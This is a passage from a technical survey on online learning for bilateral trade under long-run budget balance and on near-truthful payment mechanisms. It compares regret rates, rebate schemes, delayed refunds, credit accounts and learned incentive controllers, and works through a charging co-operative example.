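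This result is consistent with the linear losses that patient buyers can impose on a seller, because the benchmark already includes the rival's advantage from committing first. It doesn't guarantee truthful bidding. It suggests that predictable updates by an incentive controller are not always exploitable, but the proof relies on the structure of these auctions and does not carry over to arbitrary payment rules.

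### What each method assumes about patience

Only the pacing result covers a fully patient agent who takes part in every round, and it does not concern truthfulness. The rates in the table omit logarithmic factors.

| Method | Patience allowed | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen prices with random checks | Impatient agents | Few large lies in at least one equilibrium | Regret of order √T, with constants that grow with patience |
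| Noisy bid counts | Patient agents who take part in at most k rounds | One false bid gains at most khη(2 + 1/T) | Noisier prices |
| Hedge with a penalty | Impatient agents, or patient agents who take part rarely | Honesty is optimal if the others are honest | Regret of order √(αT), and very slow learning |
| Sparse Update Mechanism | Impatient agents, with a known limit on patience | Bids are close to values in every equilibrium | Regret of order √T plus a fixed share of T |
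| DRAM | Myopic agents | With high probability, honesty is optimal if the others are honest | Extra payments of order N√T, plus early checks by an expert |
| Pacing controller | Fully patient rival | The rival gains at most order T^(2/3) above its benchmark | The rival keeps the advantage of committing first |

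## Learning prices when the budget must balance only in the long run

Posted prices make honesty a dominant strategy within a round, and traders who never return have nothing to gain from influencing later rounds. Research on repeated trade between new buyers and new sellers can therefore focus on the budget.

Suppose the co-operative opens its resale scheme to passing drivers. Every hour, a new seller who values the hour at s meets a new buyer who values it at b, with both values between 0 and 1 euro. The co-operative offers the seller a payment p and asks the buyer for a price q. If both accept, the trade creates a gain of b − s and adds q − p to the co-operative's fund, which starts empty. The two prices form an *earning pair* if q is higher than p and a *subsidy pair* if q is lower.

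### When a mixture beats every single price

Suppose the values (s, b) are either (0, 0.40) or (0.60, 1), with equal probability. Every trade is worth 40 cents, but no single price suits both kinds of traders, because the first needs a price of at most 40 cents and the second a price of at least 60. The co-operative can do better by using an earning pair in half the hours and a subsidy pair in the other half.

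| Prices | Average gain from trade (euros) | Average change in the fund (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single price, such as 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Earning pair: pay 0, charge 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| Subsidy pair: pay 0.60, charge 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Alternating between the two pairs | 0.30 | 0 |

The example is an instance of a construction in *No-Regret Learning in Bilateral Trade via Global Budget Balance* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023). If the middle values were 49 and 51 cents instead of 40 and 60, the subsidy would be only 2 cents a trade. One earning hour would then fund about 12 subsidy hours, and the average gain would be 1.9 times that of the best single price. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that this ratio can approach 2 but never exceed it.

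Most of the learning results use the best single price as their benchmark, even when the operator may mix prices. Global balance still matters for these results because it can make learning possible in settings where per-round balance rules it out.

### Why balancing every round can prevent learning

The strongest guarantees cover *adversarial* values, which can follow any sequence fixed before the first round. If the budget must balance in every round, no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret against all such sequences, even if it sees both values after each round.

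To see why, start with a range of candidate prices from 40 to 60 cents. Each hour, pick two very close points u < w inside the range and toss a coin. On heads, the values are (0, u), and the range shrinks to prices up to u. On tails, they are (w, 1), and the range shrinks to prices from w upwards. Any price still in the range at the end would have produced a trade every hour, and each trade is worth at least 40 cents.

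The co-operative has to set its prices before it knows the result of the toss. It must charge at most u to make the trade on heads and pay at least w to make the trade on tails. It can't do both without paying out more than it takes in, so on average it misses at least half of the trades and falls at least 20 cents an hour short. An adversary could toss all the coins in advance, so the sequence doesn't have to react to the co-operative's prices.

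If the co-operative paid w and charged u, it would secure every trade, at a cost that could be a hundredth of a cent. Under global balance, it could cover such costs from earlier profits.

In *Tight Regret Bounds for Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025) attribute the impossibility result to earlier work by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and others. They also report that if the operator sees only who accepts, requiring the budget to balance every round can force linear regret even when s and b come from fixed, independent distributions, unless those distributions are smooth.

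### Earning first and subsidising later

The algorithm of Bernasconi and colleagues has two phases. In the second, the operator chooses among K subsidy pairs, each of which pays the seller 1/K more than it charges the buyer. The best single price always lies between the two prices of one of these pairs, so everybody who would trade at that price also trades under the pair. The pair costs the fund at most 1/K per round. It may also allow trades in which the seller values the hour more than the buyer does, but each of these reduces total value by at most 1/K. Over T rounds, using this pair instead of the best price therefore costs at most T/K in subsidies and reduces the gain from trade by at most T/K.

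The operator first has to raise this money, so it begins by posting earning pairs until the fund reaches a target. Prices that are far apart prevent many trades, but Bernasconi and colleagues show that the loss is limited, because raising the money takes long only if there is little gain to miss.

At the best single price, the gain from each trade splits into the buyer's share, which is b minus the price, and the seller's share. The buyers' shares fall into brackets of 50 cents to 1 euro, 25 to 50 cents, and so on. About log T brackets cover all but a negligible part of the buyers' total, so at least one of them contains a fraction of order 1/log T of that total. If the operator raises the buyer's price by the lowest amount in that bracket, it collects at least half of each share in the bracket. The same reasoning applies to sellers. Some earning pair therefore makes a profit of at least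 order 1/log T times the whole gain, apart from a small error due to the limited choice of prices.

If the operator sees both values after each round, it sets both K and the target to √T and uses Hedge, the learning rule described earlier, to choose pairs in both phases. For a million rounds, the target is 1,000 euros and the subsidies are 0.1 cents a trade. Regret is then of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate.

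The operator never overdraws the fund, because it offers a subsidy only if the fund could cover it. If it offered larger subsidies, it might be left with an unpaid debt, since values can follow any sequence and trade might stop at any moment. The fund cannot finish much above its target, because the later phase only spends money. It ends with between 0 and about √T euros, so the average net imbalance also goes to zero.

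### Measuring gains from yes-or-no answers

An operator who posts prices may see only whether a trade takes place. If both traders accept a price of 50 cents, the trade may have created a full euro of value or almost nothing.

The operator can use random prices to find the difference. To test a price c, it tosses a coin that lands heads with probability c. On heads, it charges the buyer c and offers the seller a random amount between 0 and c. On tails, it offers the seller c and charges the buyer a random amount between c and 1. Suppose s is 30 cents, b is 80 and c is 50. A trade then happens 40% of the time on heads and 60% on tails, so the overall probability is 0.5, equal to b − s in euros. The operator can therefore estimate the gain from the frequency of trades in such tests.

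Bernasconi and colleagues use a slightly biased version of this test for their subsidy pairs. Tests can miss good trades, so the operator has to limit how often it runs them. The operator divides the horizon into √T blocks and tests each pair once per block, at a random time. With K set to T^(1/4), the missed trades, the wider subsidy pairs and the learning errors each add regret of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, this means 1,000 blocks, about 32 pairs, subsidies of about 3 cents a trade and a fund of about 31,600 euros.

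Bernasconi and colleagues proved that regret must be at least of order T^(5/7). Chen and colleagues raised this lower bound to T^(3/4), so the algorithm's rate is essentially the best possible. Their bound holds even if values come from a fixed distribution and the operator sees each trader's answer separately. In the hard cases, the prices that would reveal the best price also lose a fixed amount of gain, and some trades destroy value, which makes subsidy pairs unattractive. If s and b are independent, Chen and colleagues' own algorithm reduces regret to order T^(2/3) by reusing tests of one price to evaluate others.

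An operator can also spend the fund to get information. In *Feature-Based Online Bilateral Trade* (2024), where the best price depends on observed features of each trade, the operator sometimes pays the buyer enough to guarantee that the buyer accepts. The trade then happens only if the seller also accepts, so the operator learns the seller's answer.

*Tight Regret Bounds for Bilateral Trade under Semi Feedback* (Jin, 2026) uses a similar idea when the operator learns one trader's value and whether a trade happens. For example, sellers might disclose the lowest price they would accept while buyers keep their limits private. In about one round in T^(1/3), Jin's algorithm pays the seller a full euro, so she is sure to accept, and charges the buyer a random price. The buyer's answer helps evaluate all K subsidy pairs at once, so the algorithm needs fewer tests. Regret is of order T^(2/3), or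 10,000 over a million rounds instead of 31,600, ignoring constants.

The table shows the best possible regret rates, as reported by Chen and colleagues and by Jin, without logarithmic factors. A rate of T means that sublinear regret is impossible.

| What the operator sees | Where values come from | Balance in every round | Global balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both values | A fixed distribution | T^(1/2) | T^(1/2) |
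| Both values | Any sequence | T | T^(1/2) |
| One value and whether they trade | A fixed distribution | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| One value and whether they trade | Any sequence | T | T^(2/3) |
| Only whether they trade | A fixed distribution, s and b independent | T | T^(2/3) |
| Only whether they trade | A fixed distribution, s and b correlated | T | T^(3/4) |
| Only whether they trade | Any sequence | T | T^(3/4) |

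These rates describe how regret grows but leave out constants, which can be very large. For an operator who sees only trades, Bernasconi and colleagues prove an explicit bound of 1282·T^(3/4)·(log T)². This is smaller than T only beyond 10^26 rounds, so it guarantees nothing over any realistic number of rounds, although the algorithm may perform much better than this.

### Lower regret with outside money

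Lunghi and colleagues show that if the operator sees only trades and may finish up to T^β euros in debt, the best possible regret is of order T^(1 − β/3), up to logarithmic factors, for any β between 3/4 and 6/7. Allowing a smaller deficit does not improve on the rate under global balance. Allowing a larger one brings no further improvement, because regret of order T^(5/7) is unavoidable even without a budget constraint.

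| Permitted deficit | Best possible regret | Deficit for a million rounds (euros) | Regret for a million rounds (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | T^(3/4) | 0 | 31,600 |
| T^(4/5) | T^(11/15) | 63,100 | 25,100 |
| T^(6/7) | T^(5/7) | 139,000 | 19,300 |

Ignoring constants, somebody would have to provide up to 139,000 euros to increase the total gain by about 12,300 euros, which is about 11 euros of outside funding for each extra euro of gain. The traders receive the subsidy, so the money isn't wasted. The subsidy per round shrinks as T grows, but at the largest useful deficit it shrinks only in inverse proportion to the seventh root of T. It averages about 14 cents over a million rounds, and T would have to reach 10^14 for it to fall to 1 cent.

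The extra money allows the operator to test fewer prices. The algorithm starts with a few subsidy pairs whose prices are far apart. Such a pair loses value only when it allows a trade in which the seller values the hour more than the buyer does. If these trades turn out to be common under one pair, the algorithm replaces it with two narrower ones. Most pairs can stay wide, but the fund then pays the gap between their prices on every trade, including the good ones.

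*Contextual Online Bilateral Trade* (2026) also considers allowing a small overall deficit instead of requiring the budget to balance in every round, for an operator who observes the circumstances of each trade before setting prices.

### Competing with the best mixture

In the two-type example, an algorithm could have no regret against the best single price and still gain only 20 cents an hour, even though alternating would gain 30. A stricter benchmark is the best fixed mixture of price pairs whose payments balance on average.

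No algorithm can match this benchmark against adversarial values, even if it sees both values after each round. Bernasconi and colleagues prove this with sequences whose first half contains only the values (0, 1/3) and (2/3, 1). Because trade might stop halfway, the algorithm cannot have spent more than it has earned by then, so it can subsidise only about a third of those hours. If traders of just one kind arrive in the second half, a mixture chosen with hindsight could have subsidised more at first and recovered the money later. The algorithm gains at most 5/18 euro an hour on average, while the best mixture gains at least 2/7, so it falls behind by at least 0.8 cents an hour.

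The best mixture gains at most twice as much as the best single price, so an algorithm with low regret against the best single price still guarantees about half of the best mixture's gain. Ma, Song and Tong (2026) show in *Optimal Online Learning in Bilateral Trade Through Interest* that no algorithm can guarantee a larger share when values are adversarial.

Stronger guarantees are possible in stable markets. Lunghi, Piccinato and colleagues (2026), in *A Stronger Benchmark for Online Bilateral Trade*, achieve regret of order T^(3/4) against the best mixture, up to logarithmic factors, when values come from a fixed distribution with bounded density. Bounded density prevents values from concentrating at single points. The two-type example violates this condition, but would satisfy it if each value varied randomly by a few cents.

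The rate is the same as for a single price, although the operator must compare about K² price pairs instead of K prices. The algorithm builds up a fund, uses each test to evaluate many pairs, and then learns which mixtures of pairs the fund can cover. Without bounded density, regret can be linear, because a tiny change in prices may admit many traders whose trades create no value but still use up the fund. The operator cannot reliably find the narrow range of prices that excludes them.

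Lunghi, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Regret Minimization in Bilateral Trade With Perturbed Markets*, measure market disturbance by a number C, the sum over all rounds of how far the distribution of values departs from its usual form. Each round adds at most 1, so if rounds last an hour, two weeks of unusual holiday traffic would add at most 336 to C. When the usual distribution is smooth, regret against the best mixture is of order T^(3/4) + C log T, where the first term again omits logarithmic factors. Regret against the best single price stays at order T^(3/4), however large C is.

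Their algorithm is another primal-dual method, this time with a shadow price on money. It looks for prices that maximise the gain from trade plus the shadow price times the change in the fund. It switches to earning money whenever the fund is below 1 euro, the largest subsidy that a single trade could need. The proof works because rounds that overspend also produce extra gain, which makes up for the trades missed while the fund recovers.

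### Interest on the fund

An operator that earns first and subsidises later can collect interest in between. Airbnb, which generally holds guests' payments until after check-in, earned $721 million in interest in 2023, some of it on its own cash and investments. Ma and colleagues therefore add an interest rate of r per round to the model.

Against adversarial values, their algorithm first earns a profit of 1/T from a single trade. It leaves this money to earn interest while it runs the two-phase algorithm, which never draws on the initial profit. Once the fund reaches T, their algorithm switches to the one that runs a deficit of up to T^(6/7). If the interest rate r is at least T^(−20/21), regret falls to order T^(5/7), which would otherwise require outside money. If r is 1/T or less, interest does not improve on the T^(3/4) regret rate.

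This would be a poor funding plan for the co-operative. With a million rounds, the initial profit is a ten-thousandth of a cent and has to grow to a million euros, which would take more than 900 years at 3% a year. The algorithm would then need at most about 139,000 euros of the million, so it would satisfy global balance but leave a large surplus.

Interest is more useful in a stable market, where the operator can use an earning pair in the early rounds and a subsidy pair in the later ones. In the two-type example, suppose r is 1/T, so that money held from start to finish grows by a factor of about 2.7. If the co-operative knows the distribution, it needs to earn during only the first 38% of the hours and can subsidise the other 62%. The average gain rises from 30 to 32.4 cents.

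If the operator has to learn a fixed distribution, the best possible regret begins to fall once r exceeds T^(−9/8), and it reaches order T^(5/7) when r is 1/T. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, r = T^(−9/8) gives total interest of about 20% over the whole horizon, which would take about six years to accrue at 3% a year.

When values are adversarial and the benchmark is the best mixture, higher interest reduces the share that an algorithm can guarantee from a half to a third, presumably because a mixture chosen with hindsight can make better use of the interest.

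### When traders come back

The learning guarantees assume that every trader is new. Regular traders may hold out for better prices, like the strategic buyers that Amin and colleagues study, and holding out can also stop the fund from growing. In the two-type example, a seller who values the hour at 0 receives nothing in an earning hour and 60 cents in a subsidy hour. If enough sellers wait for the subsidies, the co-operative never raises the money to pay for them. The algorithm's regret could still look low, as with the buyer who refused every price above 10 cents.

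Subsidies can also attract people who have no reason to trade. Suppose two members agree to pose as seller and buyer for an hour that neither wants. The co-operative pays one of them 60 cents and charges the other 40, so together they take 20 cents from the fund. Posted prices don't prevent this collusion, and regular traders have more opportunities to arrange it.

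## Near-truthfulness and long-run balance in one mechanism

Most methods for keeping agents honest when they return let the operator keep whatever it collects, while the algorithms that balance a fund assume that no trader comes back. A co-operative whose members share a charger for years must guarantee both honesty and balance, and each makes the other harder to achieve. If a member's report adds a euro to the fund, the co-operative must eventually pay that euro out to return the fund to zero. If she gets any of it back, she has a reason to lie.

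### What a lie can earn through later payments

Suppose one report can change Ana's own payments to or from the co-operative by at most d euros in each later round, and she values each round g times as much as the one before. The change is worth at most dg in the next round, dg² in the one after, and so on, which adds up to

dg + dg² + dg³ + … = dg/(1 − g).

If d is 1 cent, she can gain at most 9 cents when g is 0.9 and 99 cents when g is 0.99. If she is patient, the limit is d times the number of rounds left, or 10 euros with 1,000 rounds to go. This bound covers only money. A false report may also change who wins later, but slow updates and privacy can limit that effect.

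The gains add up if Ana lies repeatedly. Over T rounds, a patient agent's total gain is at most dT(T − 1)/2, so this bound guarantees a vanishing average gain only if d shrinks faster than 1/T. A refund that follows a running average doesn't meet this condition. Suppose that every hour, the co-operative pays each of ten members a tenth of its average surplus so far. One report barely changes the average, but it affects every later refund. Over a long horizon, a patient member who adds a euro to the surplus every hour gets back about 10 cents for each euro.

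Later charges distort reports too. In the resale example, VCG loses b − s on every trade between Ana and Ben. Suppose the co-operative later bills each of them for half of this loss. If Ben is patient and Ana is honest, his expected utility from reporting r is

br − r²/2 − r²/4,

so he does best to report two-thirds of his value. The account balances, but the pair miss every trade in which Ana's value lies between his report and his true value. The flat fees described earlier avoid this problem because no report affects them, but the co-operative has to know the average deficit to set them.

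### Rebates in an auction with ten bidders

Suppose ten members bid for each hour. Ana bids 8 euros, Ben 5 and Chloe 3, and the other seven bid less. Ana pays Ben's bid of 5 euros, and the co-operative returns 50 cents to each member. As in the three-member auction, Ben can raise his refund by overbidding, but he now gains only a tenth of any price rise he causes.

Ben usually doesn't know the other bids, so a higher bid may win him an hour for more than it is worth to him. Suppose the other nine are honest and their values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12 euros. If Ben's value is v, his best bid r satisfies

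r − v = (12 − r)/10.

When his value is 5 euros, he bids about 5.64. Overbidding gains him less than a tenth of a cent on average, because he is rarely the runner-up at that price. If his values vary in the same way as the others', he gains about 9 euros over a year of hourly auctions. The auction with equal rebates is therefore nearly truthful here, but an operator who learned from the bids would still overestimate what members are willing to pay.

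Cavallo's rebate removes this incentive because it ignores the recipient's own bid. With ten members, each receives a tenth of the second-highest bid among the other nine. That bid is Chloe's 3 euros for Ana and Ben, who get 30 cents each, and Ben's 5 euros for everyone else, who get 50 cents each. The co-operative returns 4.60 euros and keeps 40 cents. If b₂ and b₃ are the second- and third-highest bids, it always keeps

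b₂ − (2b₃ + 8b₂)/10 = 0.2(b₂ − b₃).

When values are uniform between 0 and 12, the leftover averages about 22 cents an hour, compared with an average price of 9.82 euros. It keeps accumulating and reaches about 1,900 euros after a year. Cavallo's rebate therefore satisfies global balance, but its average net imbalance does not go to zero.

If the co-operative divided the leftover equally at the end of the year, part of the incentive to lie would return. Ben would gain 2 cents for each euro he added to the price. Chloe would gain 2 cents for each euro she cut from her bid, as long as she stayed in third place.

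A co-operative with two chargers and a separate group of members for each could pay each group's leftover to the other group. No member's report would then affect their own refund, and the account would balance exactly. This works only if the groups don't collude. It also wastes value whenever a member of one group would have made better use of the other group's charger.

### Paying refunds later

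Delaying payments reduces impatient members' incentive to misreport. Suppose the co-operative splits each hour's revenue equally among the ten members but pays it out L hours later. One report can raise the price by at most 12 euros, so the member who makes it gains at most 1.20·g^L euros, valued at the time of the report.

If members value each hour 1% less than the one before, a delay of 903 hours, or about 38 days, reduces the most a member can gain from one lie to 1.20/8,760 euros. A member who lied every hour for a year would then gain at most 1.20 euros in total, with each gain valued at the time of the lie. The account would hold about 4,500 euros if the price were usually 5. The required delay grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, so the total gain can stay bounded while the average imbalance goes to zero as the horizon grows.

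Both guarantees hold in this case only because the members are extremely impatient. For the same limit to hold for someone who discounts by 5% a year, the delay would have to be about 177 years, and no delay deters a fully patient member. The calculation also assumes that the auction has no learned minimum price. Such a price would give members another reason to lie.

### A controller that learns its payments and balances them

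The controller that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026 learns agents' preferences and drives the average imbalance to zero, but does not deal with manipulation. It governs a system whose state, such as the pollution in several bodies of water, changes with everyone's actions:

x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + B₁u₁(t) + … + B_L·u_L(t).

Here x is a list of n numbers describing the state, u_i is agent i's action, and the planner knows the matrices A and B_i. Each agent has a private quadratic cost that increases with the squared distance between the state and the agent's target, and with the square of the agent's effort. The planner has its own quadratic cost and wants the actions that minimise it.

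The planner charges agent i an amount that is linear in the state and in the agent's action, plus a constant. Because the marginal value of a quadratic cost is linear, a suitable linear charge can move the equilibrium to the social optimum. The planner then sets the constants so that the transfers cancel, as with Ana's energy charge.

Time consists of seasons, each with a fixed number of steps. In season h, the controller works as follows:

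1. It observes the starting state and calculates balanced payments that would produce the social optimum if its current estimates were right.
2. It limits the overall size of the payment coefficients to log(h + 1), so that poor early estimates cannot produce extreme charges.
3. It adds a random disturbance to the coefficients, with an average of zero and a size proportional to h^(−γ).
4. The agents see the payments and play the equilibrium of that season.
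5. The planner observes states and actions with some noise and updates its estimates.

The estimates come from a regression on the same kind of equilibrium equations that Ratliff and Fiez use. Noise in the observed states and actions would bias an ordinary regression, so Zhang and colleagues subtract the expected bias. The planner has to know the variance of the noise to calculate this bias.

The disturbance γ determines how fast the planner learns. Zhang and colleagues prove that information about even the least well measured combination of weights grows at least as fast as h^(1 − 2nγ). The dimension n matters because the planner disturbs payments instead of actions, so each disturbance has to pass through the agents' responses and the system's dynamics before it reveals anything about the agents' costs.

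After H seasons, and without logarithmic factors, the bounds are

average regret: H^(−1 + 4nγ) + H^(−2γ)

average net imbalance: H^(−1/2 + 2nγ) + H^(−γ).

In each line, the term containing n comes from estimation errors and the other comes from the disturbance. A disturbance that shrinks quickly does less direct harm but leads to larger estimation errors. The two terms are of equal order when γ = 1/(4n + 2). Average regret then falls as H^(−1/(2n + 1)), and average net imbalance falls as H^(−1/(4n + 2)).

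Regret falls twice as fast because total cost is nearly flat around its minimum, while transfers are not. In the energy example, the balanced charge of 3x − 12 for x units reduces Ana's use from 7 units to the target of 4. If the co-operative overestimates by e how much she would use if power were free, it charges (3 + e)(x − 4), she uses 4 − e, and the co-operative loses 3e + e². Reducing e from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the squared distance from the target by a factor of 25, from 0.25 to 0.01, but cuts the deficit by a factor of less than 6, from 1.75 to 0.31.

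The table shows how slowly the guaranteed values fall, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| State dimension n | Average regret after 10,000 seasons | Average imbalance after 10,000 seasons | Increase in seasons needed to cut the imbalance tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 10^6 times |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 10^10 times |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 10^42 times |

In Zhang and colleagues' pollution example, a season is a month, so 10,000 seasons would take more than 800 years. The real imbalance may shrink faster than the bound, because the proof adds up the size of each season's imbalance without letting surpluses offset deficits. Some of the effect of a disturbance that averages zero should cancel out over time.

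Their simulation shows why the disturbance is necessary. With three countries and two bodies of water, the estimates kept improving under the controller but got stuck at a much larger error under a comparison method without random disturbances. However, the simulation doesn't test the balanced rate, because it used γ = 0.03 instead of the balanced value of 0.1. With γ = 0.03, the disturbance would still have 76% of its original size after 10,000 seasons, and the theorem guarantees only that the average imbalance falls as H^(−0.03).

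The proof assumes that agents never try to influence the estimates, but balanced payments can give them a reason to. Suppose the co-operative estimates Ana's demand from the first hour and then keeps its payment rule fixed. If the estimate is right, she draws 4 units, pays nothing, and bears an inconvenience of 4.50 euros an hour. If it is wrong by e in either direction, her hourly cost is

4.50 − e²/2,

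as long as she still draws some energy. An accurate estimate is the worst one for her. If the co-operative believes that she would draw 9 units free, it charges her 5x − 20. She draws 2 units and receives 10 euros, which more than covers her extra inconvenience.

To shift the estimate by e, Ana must change her first draw by e, and she loses e²/2 once. Over a long horizon, this benefits her if she values each hour more than half as much as the one before. Without the balancing constant, she could gain only by understating her demand, but with it she can also gain by exaggerating. Zhang and colleagues' planner keeps updating its estimates, so an agent might have to keep up the pretence, but the theorem does not limit how much the agent could gain. Güçlü and colleagues prove a lower bound for a related quadratic game, which suggests that some loss from manipulation is unavoidable.

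### Capping what a member can avoid paying

An operator can limit both lying and its own losses by restricting how far each member's payments may fall behind. *Ex-post IR Dynamic Auctions with Cost-per-Action Payments* (Shen, Wang and Zuo, 2018) applies this idea to auctions in which winners discover an item's value only after they receive it. For example, an advertiser may pay only for purchases on its own website, and the advertising platform cannot see those purchases.

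Suppose a charging hour is worth 12 euros to Ana if she needs the car the next morning and 4 if she doesn't, with equal probability. She bids her average value of 8 and wins at a price of 5. Afterwards she reports what the hour was worth and pays 5/8 of that amount. If she reports honestly, she pays 7.50 or 2.50, which averages 5 and never exceeds her value.

She could always claim that the hour was worth nothing. To prevent this, the co-operative keeps a *credit account* for her, which records the difference between her payments and the 5 euros she should pay on average. As her shortfall approaches a quota, the co-operative reduces her chance of getting an hour, eventually to zero. An honest member's balance drifts by only about the square root of the number of rounds, so a quota slightly larger than that rarely affects her.

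Shen and colleagues prove that, whatever the others do, a member's total gain over the whole horizon is at most twice the final quota plus the highest possible value. This bound is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Each member's payments also fall short of what the original auction would have charged by at most the quota. Both bounds hold for fully patient members, because the underlying auction does not learn.

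The quota has to be large. With ten members, values up to 12 euros and a 1% chance of ever restricting any honest member, the formula gives about 9,600 euros after 10,000 hours. If Ana won a tenth of those hours at 5 euros each, she would owe 5,000 euros, so she could pay nothing without exceeding the quota. But after a million hours at the same rate, she would owe 500,000 euros and the quota would be about 109,000.

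Some gain from lying is unavoidable if honest winners must never lose money in a round. A winner with no interest in later rounds would report a value of zero and owe nothing. Shen and colleagues use this case to prove that an exactly truthful mechanism with this guarantee could never charge anyone.

### Credits instead of money

The budget problem changes if the operator uses an artificial currency. In *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025), agents receive credits that are worthless once the horizon ends. Suppose three research groups share a telescope that can run on at most 300 of the next 1,000 nights, and each group gets 100 credits. Whenever the telescope runs, the groups that receive the data together pay at least one credit, so it cannot run on more than 300 nights, whatever the groups report.

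The groups do not report honestly, because credits have no other use. If only one group wanted the telescope and never valued a night at more than half a unit, it would never get a night by reporting honestly, because a night would cost it a whole credit. It would do better to inflate its reports. Onyeze and colleagues prove that an approximate equilibrium exists in which each group multiplies its values by a constant, chosen so that it expects to use up its credits at the end. If the rule for each night would be truthful with real money, the total a group could gain by switching to any other strategy grows more slowly than the number of nights.

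An operator could learn from these reports which nights a group values most, but not how its values compare with another group's. The allocation is also only approximately fair. With high probability, no set of groups could use its own share of nights to make all its members better off by more than a factor of

1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n,

apart from a term that vanishes with T. For three groups, the factor is 1.83. The guarantee applies to an equilibrium in which nobody runs out of credits early. If some groups spend too fast, the others may do best to follow, since a group without credits can no longer share the cost of a night.

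### Payments between neighbours

Agents can also pay each other directly, which keeps the budget balanced at every step. In *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, Chen and Wang (2026) use such payments when several agents train a shared model without a central server. Each agent adjusts its copy of the model to fit its own data and averages the result with its neighbours' copies.

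An agent can pull the model towards its own data by exaggerating its adjustments. If five agents are estimating a common average and one multiplies its adjustments by six, the final estimate ends up half as far from that agent's own average but is less accurate for the group as a whole.

To discourage this, every pair of neighbours compares how abruptly their models have changed. If θ(t) is an agent's model at step t, the measure is the squared length of

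θ(t + 1) − 2θ(t) + θ(t − 1).

The agent with the larger measure pays the other agent the difference between their measures multiplied by a coefficient C_t. Both can check the amount because they have already exchanged their models.

Chen and Wang prove that an agent's total gain from manipulation stays finite over an infinite horizon, provided the others are honest. The model also converges to the right answer. For this, C_t has to keep rising on a schedule set by their theorem. An honest agent's expected payment still goes to zero, because the models converge. Halving the limit on the total gain requires doubling C_t, and Chen and Wang acknowledge that higher payments may deter agents from taking part. An honest agent whose data produce unusually abrupt changes also has to pay.

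The theorem covers only two kinds of manipulation, exaggerated adjustments and added noise. In experiments where two of five agents manipulated their adjustments, a large enough coefficient made honesty the best choice for those two. In the image-classification comparison, the coefficient rose only as about t^0.08, much more slowly than the theorem requires, so the comparison did not test the theorem's schedule.

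### When somebody has to cover the cost

In other learning problems, truthfulness may require outside money. Federated learning lets organisations such as hospitals train a joint model without sharing their raw data. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) considers a planner who asks each participant to describe its data and then decides how many labelled examples each must provide. Participants might misdescribe their data to be asked for fewer examples.

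The planner can prevent this by reimbursing each participant's labelling costs, plus or minus a constant. The participant then cares only whether the model is accurate enough for its own data, and an honest description guarantees that. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, for two participants, these are the only truthful payment rules in which a participant's own report affects its payment only through the resulting contributions. The proof requires the algorithm that sets the contributions to meet a technical condition, and their own algorithm meets it when contributions are large enough.

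They conclude that "some external budget or cost sharing is unavoidable". The constants can act as entry fees that recover part of the cost. If two clinics together must label 500 examples at 1 euro each, a fee of 250 euros per clinic covers the cost. But if different reports led to a plan with 700 examples, the same fees would leave the planner 200 euros short. A clinic's fee can depend on the other clinic's report but not on its own. As in the Green–Laffont result, such fees can cover the cost for every pair of reports only if the total cost is the sum of a part that depends on one report and a part that depends on the other.

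A limited subsidy may be acceptable if it shrinks as the operator learns. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models*, study a platform that decides how strongly each advertiser may influence a chatbot's answers over the next hour or day. Testing every combination of influence levels would take too much computing, so the platform looks for a good one and estimates the VCG payments. If its choice is within ε of the largest possible total value, an advertiser can gain at most ε by lying and lose at most ε by taking part. With n advertisers, the platform needs a subsidy of at most nε.

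These limits apply to a single period. With ten advertisers and an ε of 1 euro every hour, the subsidy could reach 87,600 euros a year. If ε were instead 1/√t euros in hour t, the limit for the first year would be about 1,900 euros. Liu and colleagues give no limit on the surplus that VCG may collect, or on what an advertiser could gain by influencing later periods.

### Guarantees and assumptions compared

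In some mechanisms, the agents do the learning. In *A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability*, Garjani, Shokri and Kebriaei (2026) construct a fixed quadratic payment rule for agents who request resources and propose prices for them. At the unique equilibrium, the allocation is efficient, payments sum to zero, and no agent is worse off for taking part. The agents find this equilibrium by repeatedly adjusting their requests and prices, but payments need not balance before then.

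None of these results, which the table summarizes, covers an operator that learns its payment rule from data while keeping its account near zero and limiting what a fully patient agent can gain by steering that rule.

| Mechanism | Gain from lying | Budget | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rebates, ten bidders | A tenth of any price rise the runner-up causes | Balances every round | Bids do not affect later rules |
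| Cavallo's rebates, ten bidders | None | Keeps 0.2 times the gap between the second and third bids | Bids do not affect later rules |
| Delayed equal rebates | Bounded in total | Account holds L rounds of revenue | Impatient members with a known discount rate |
| Linear-quadratic controller (Zhang and colleagues) | No limit proved | Average imbalance falls as H^(−1/(4n + 2)) | Known dynamics, and agents play each season's equilibrium |
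| Credit accounts (Shen and colleagues) | Order √T in total, without logarithmic factors | Each member's shortfall stays within a quota | The underlying auction is truthful and does not learn |
| Artificial currency (Onyeze and colleagues) | Sublinear gain from leaving an equilibrium with scaled reports | Uses no money and never exceeds the resource limit | Values come from a fixed distribution |
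| Payments between neighbours (Chen and Wang) | Finite in total | Balances every step | Others are honest, and manipulation takes limited forms |
| Reimbursement of contributions (Procaccia and colleagues) | None | Planner pays the costs, less any fees | Known costs and enforceable contributions |
| Estimated VCG for advertising (Liu and colleagues) | At most ε per period | Subsidy of at most nε per period | The platform's choice is within ε of the best |
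| Fixed quadratic payments (Garjani and colleagues) | None at equilibrium | Balances at equilibrium | Agents follow a learning procedure that converges |

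## Testing incentive controllers built from neural networks

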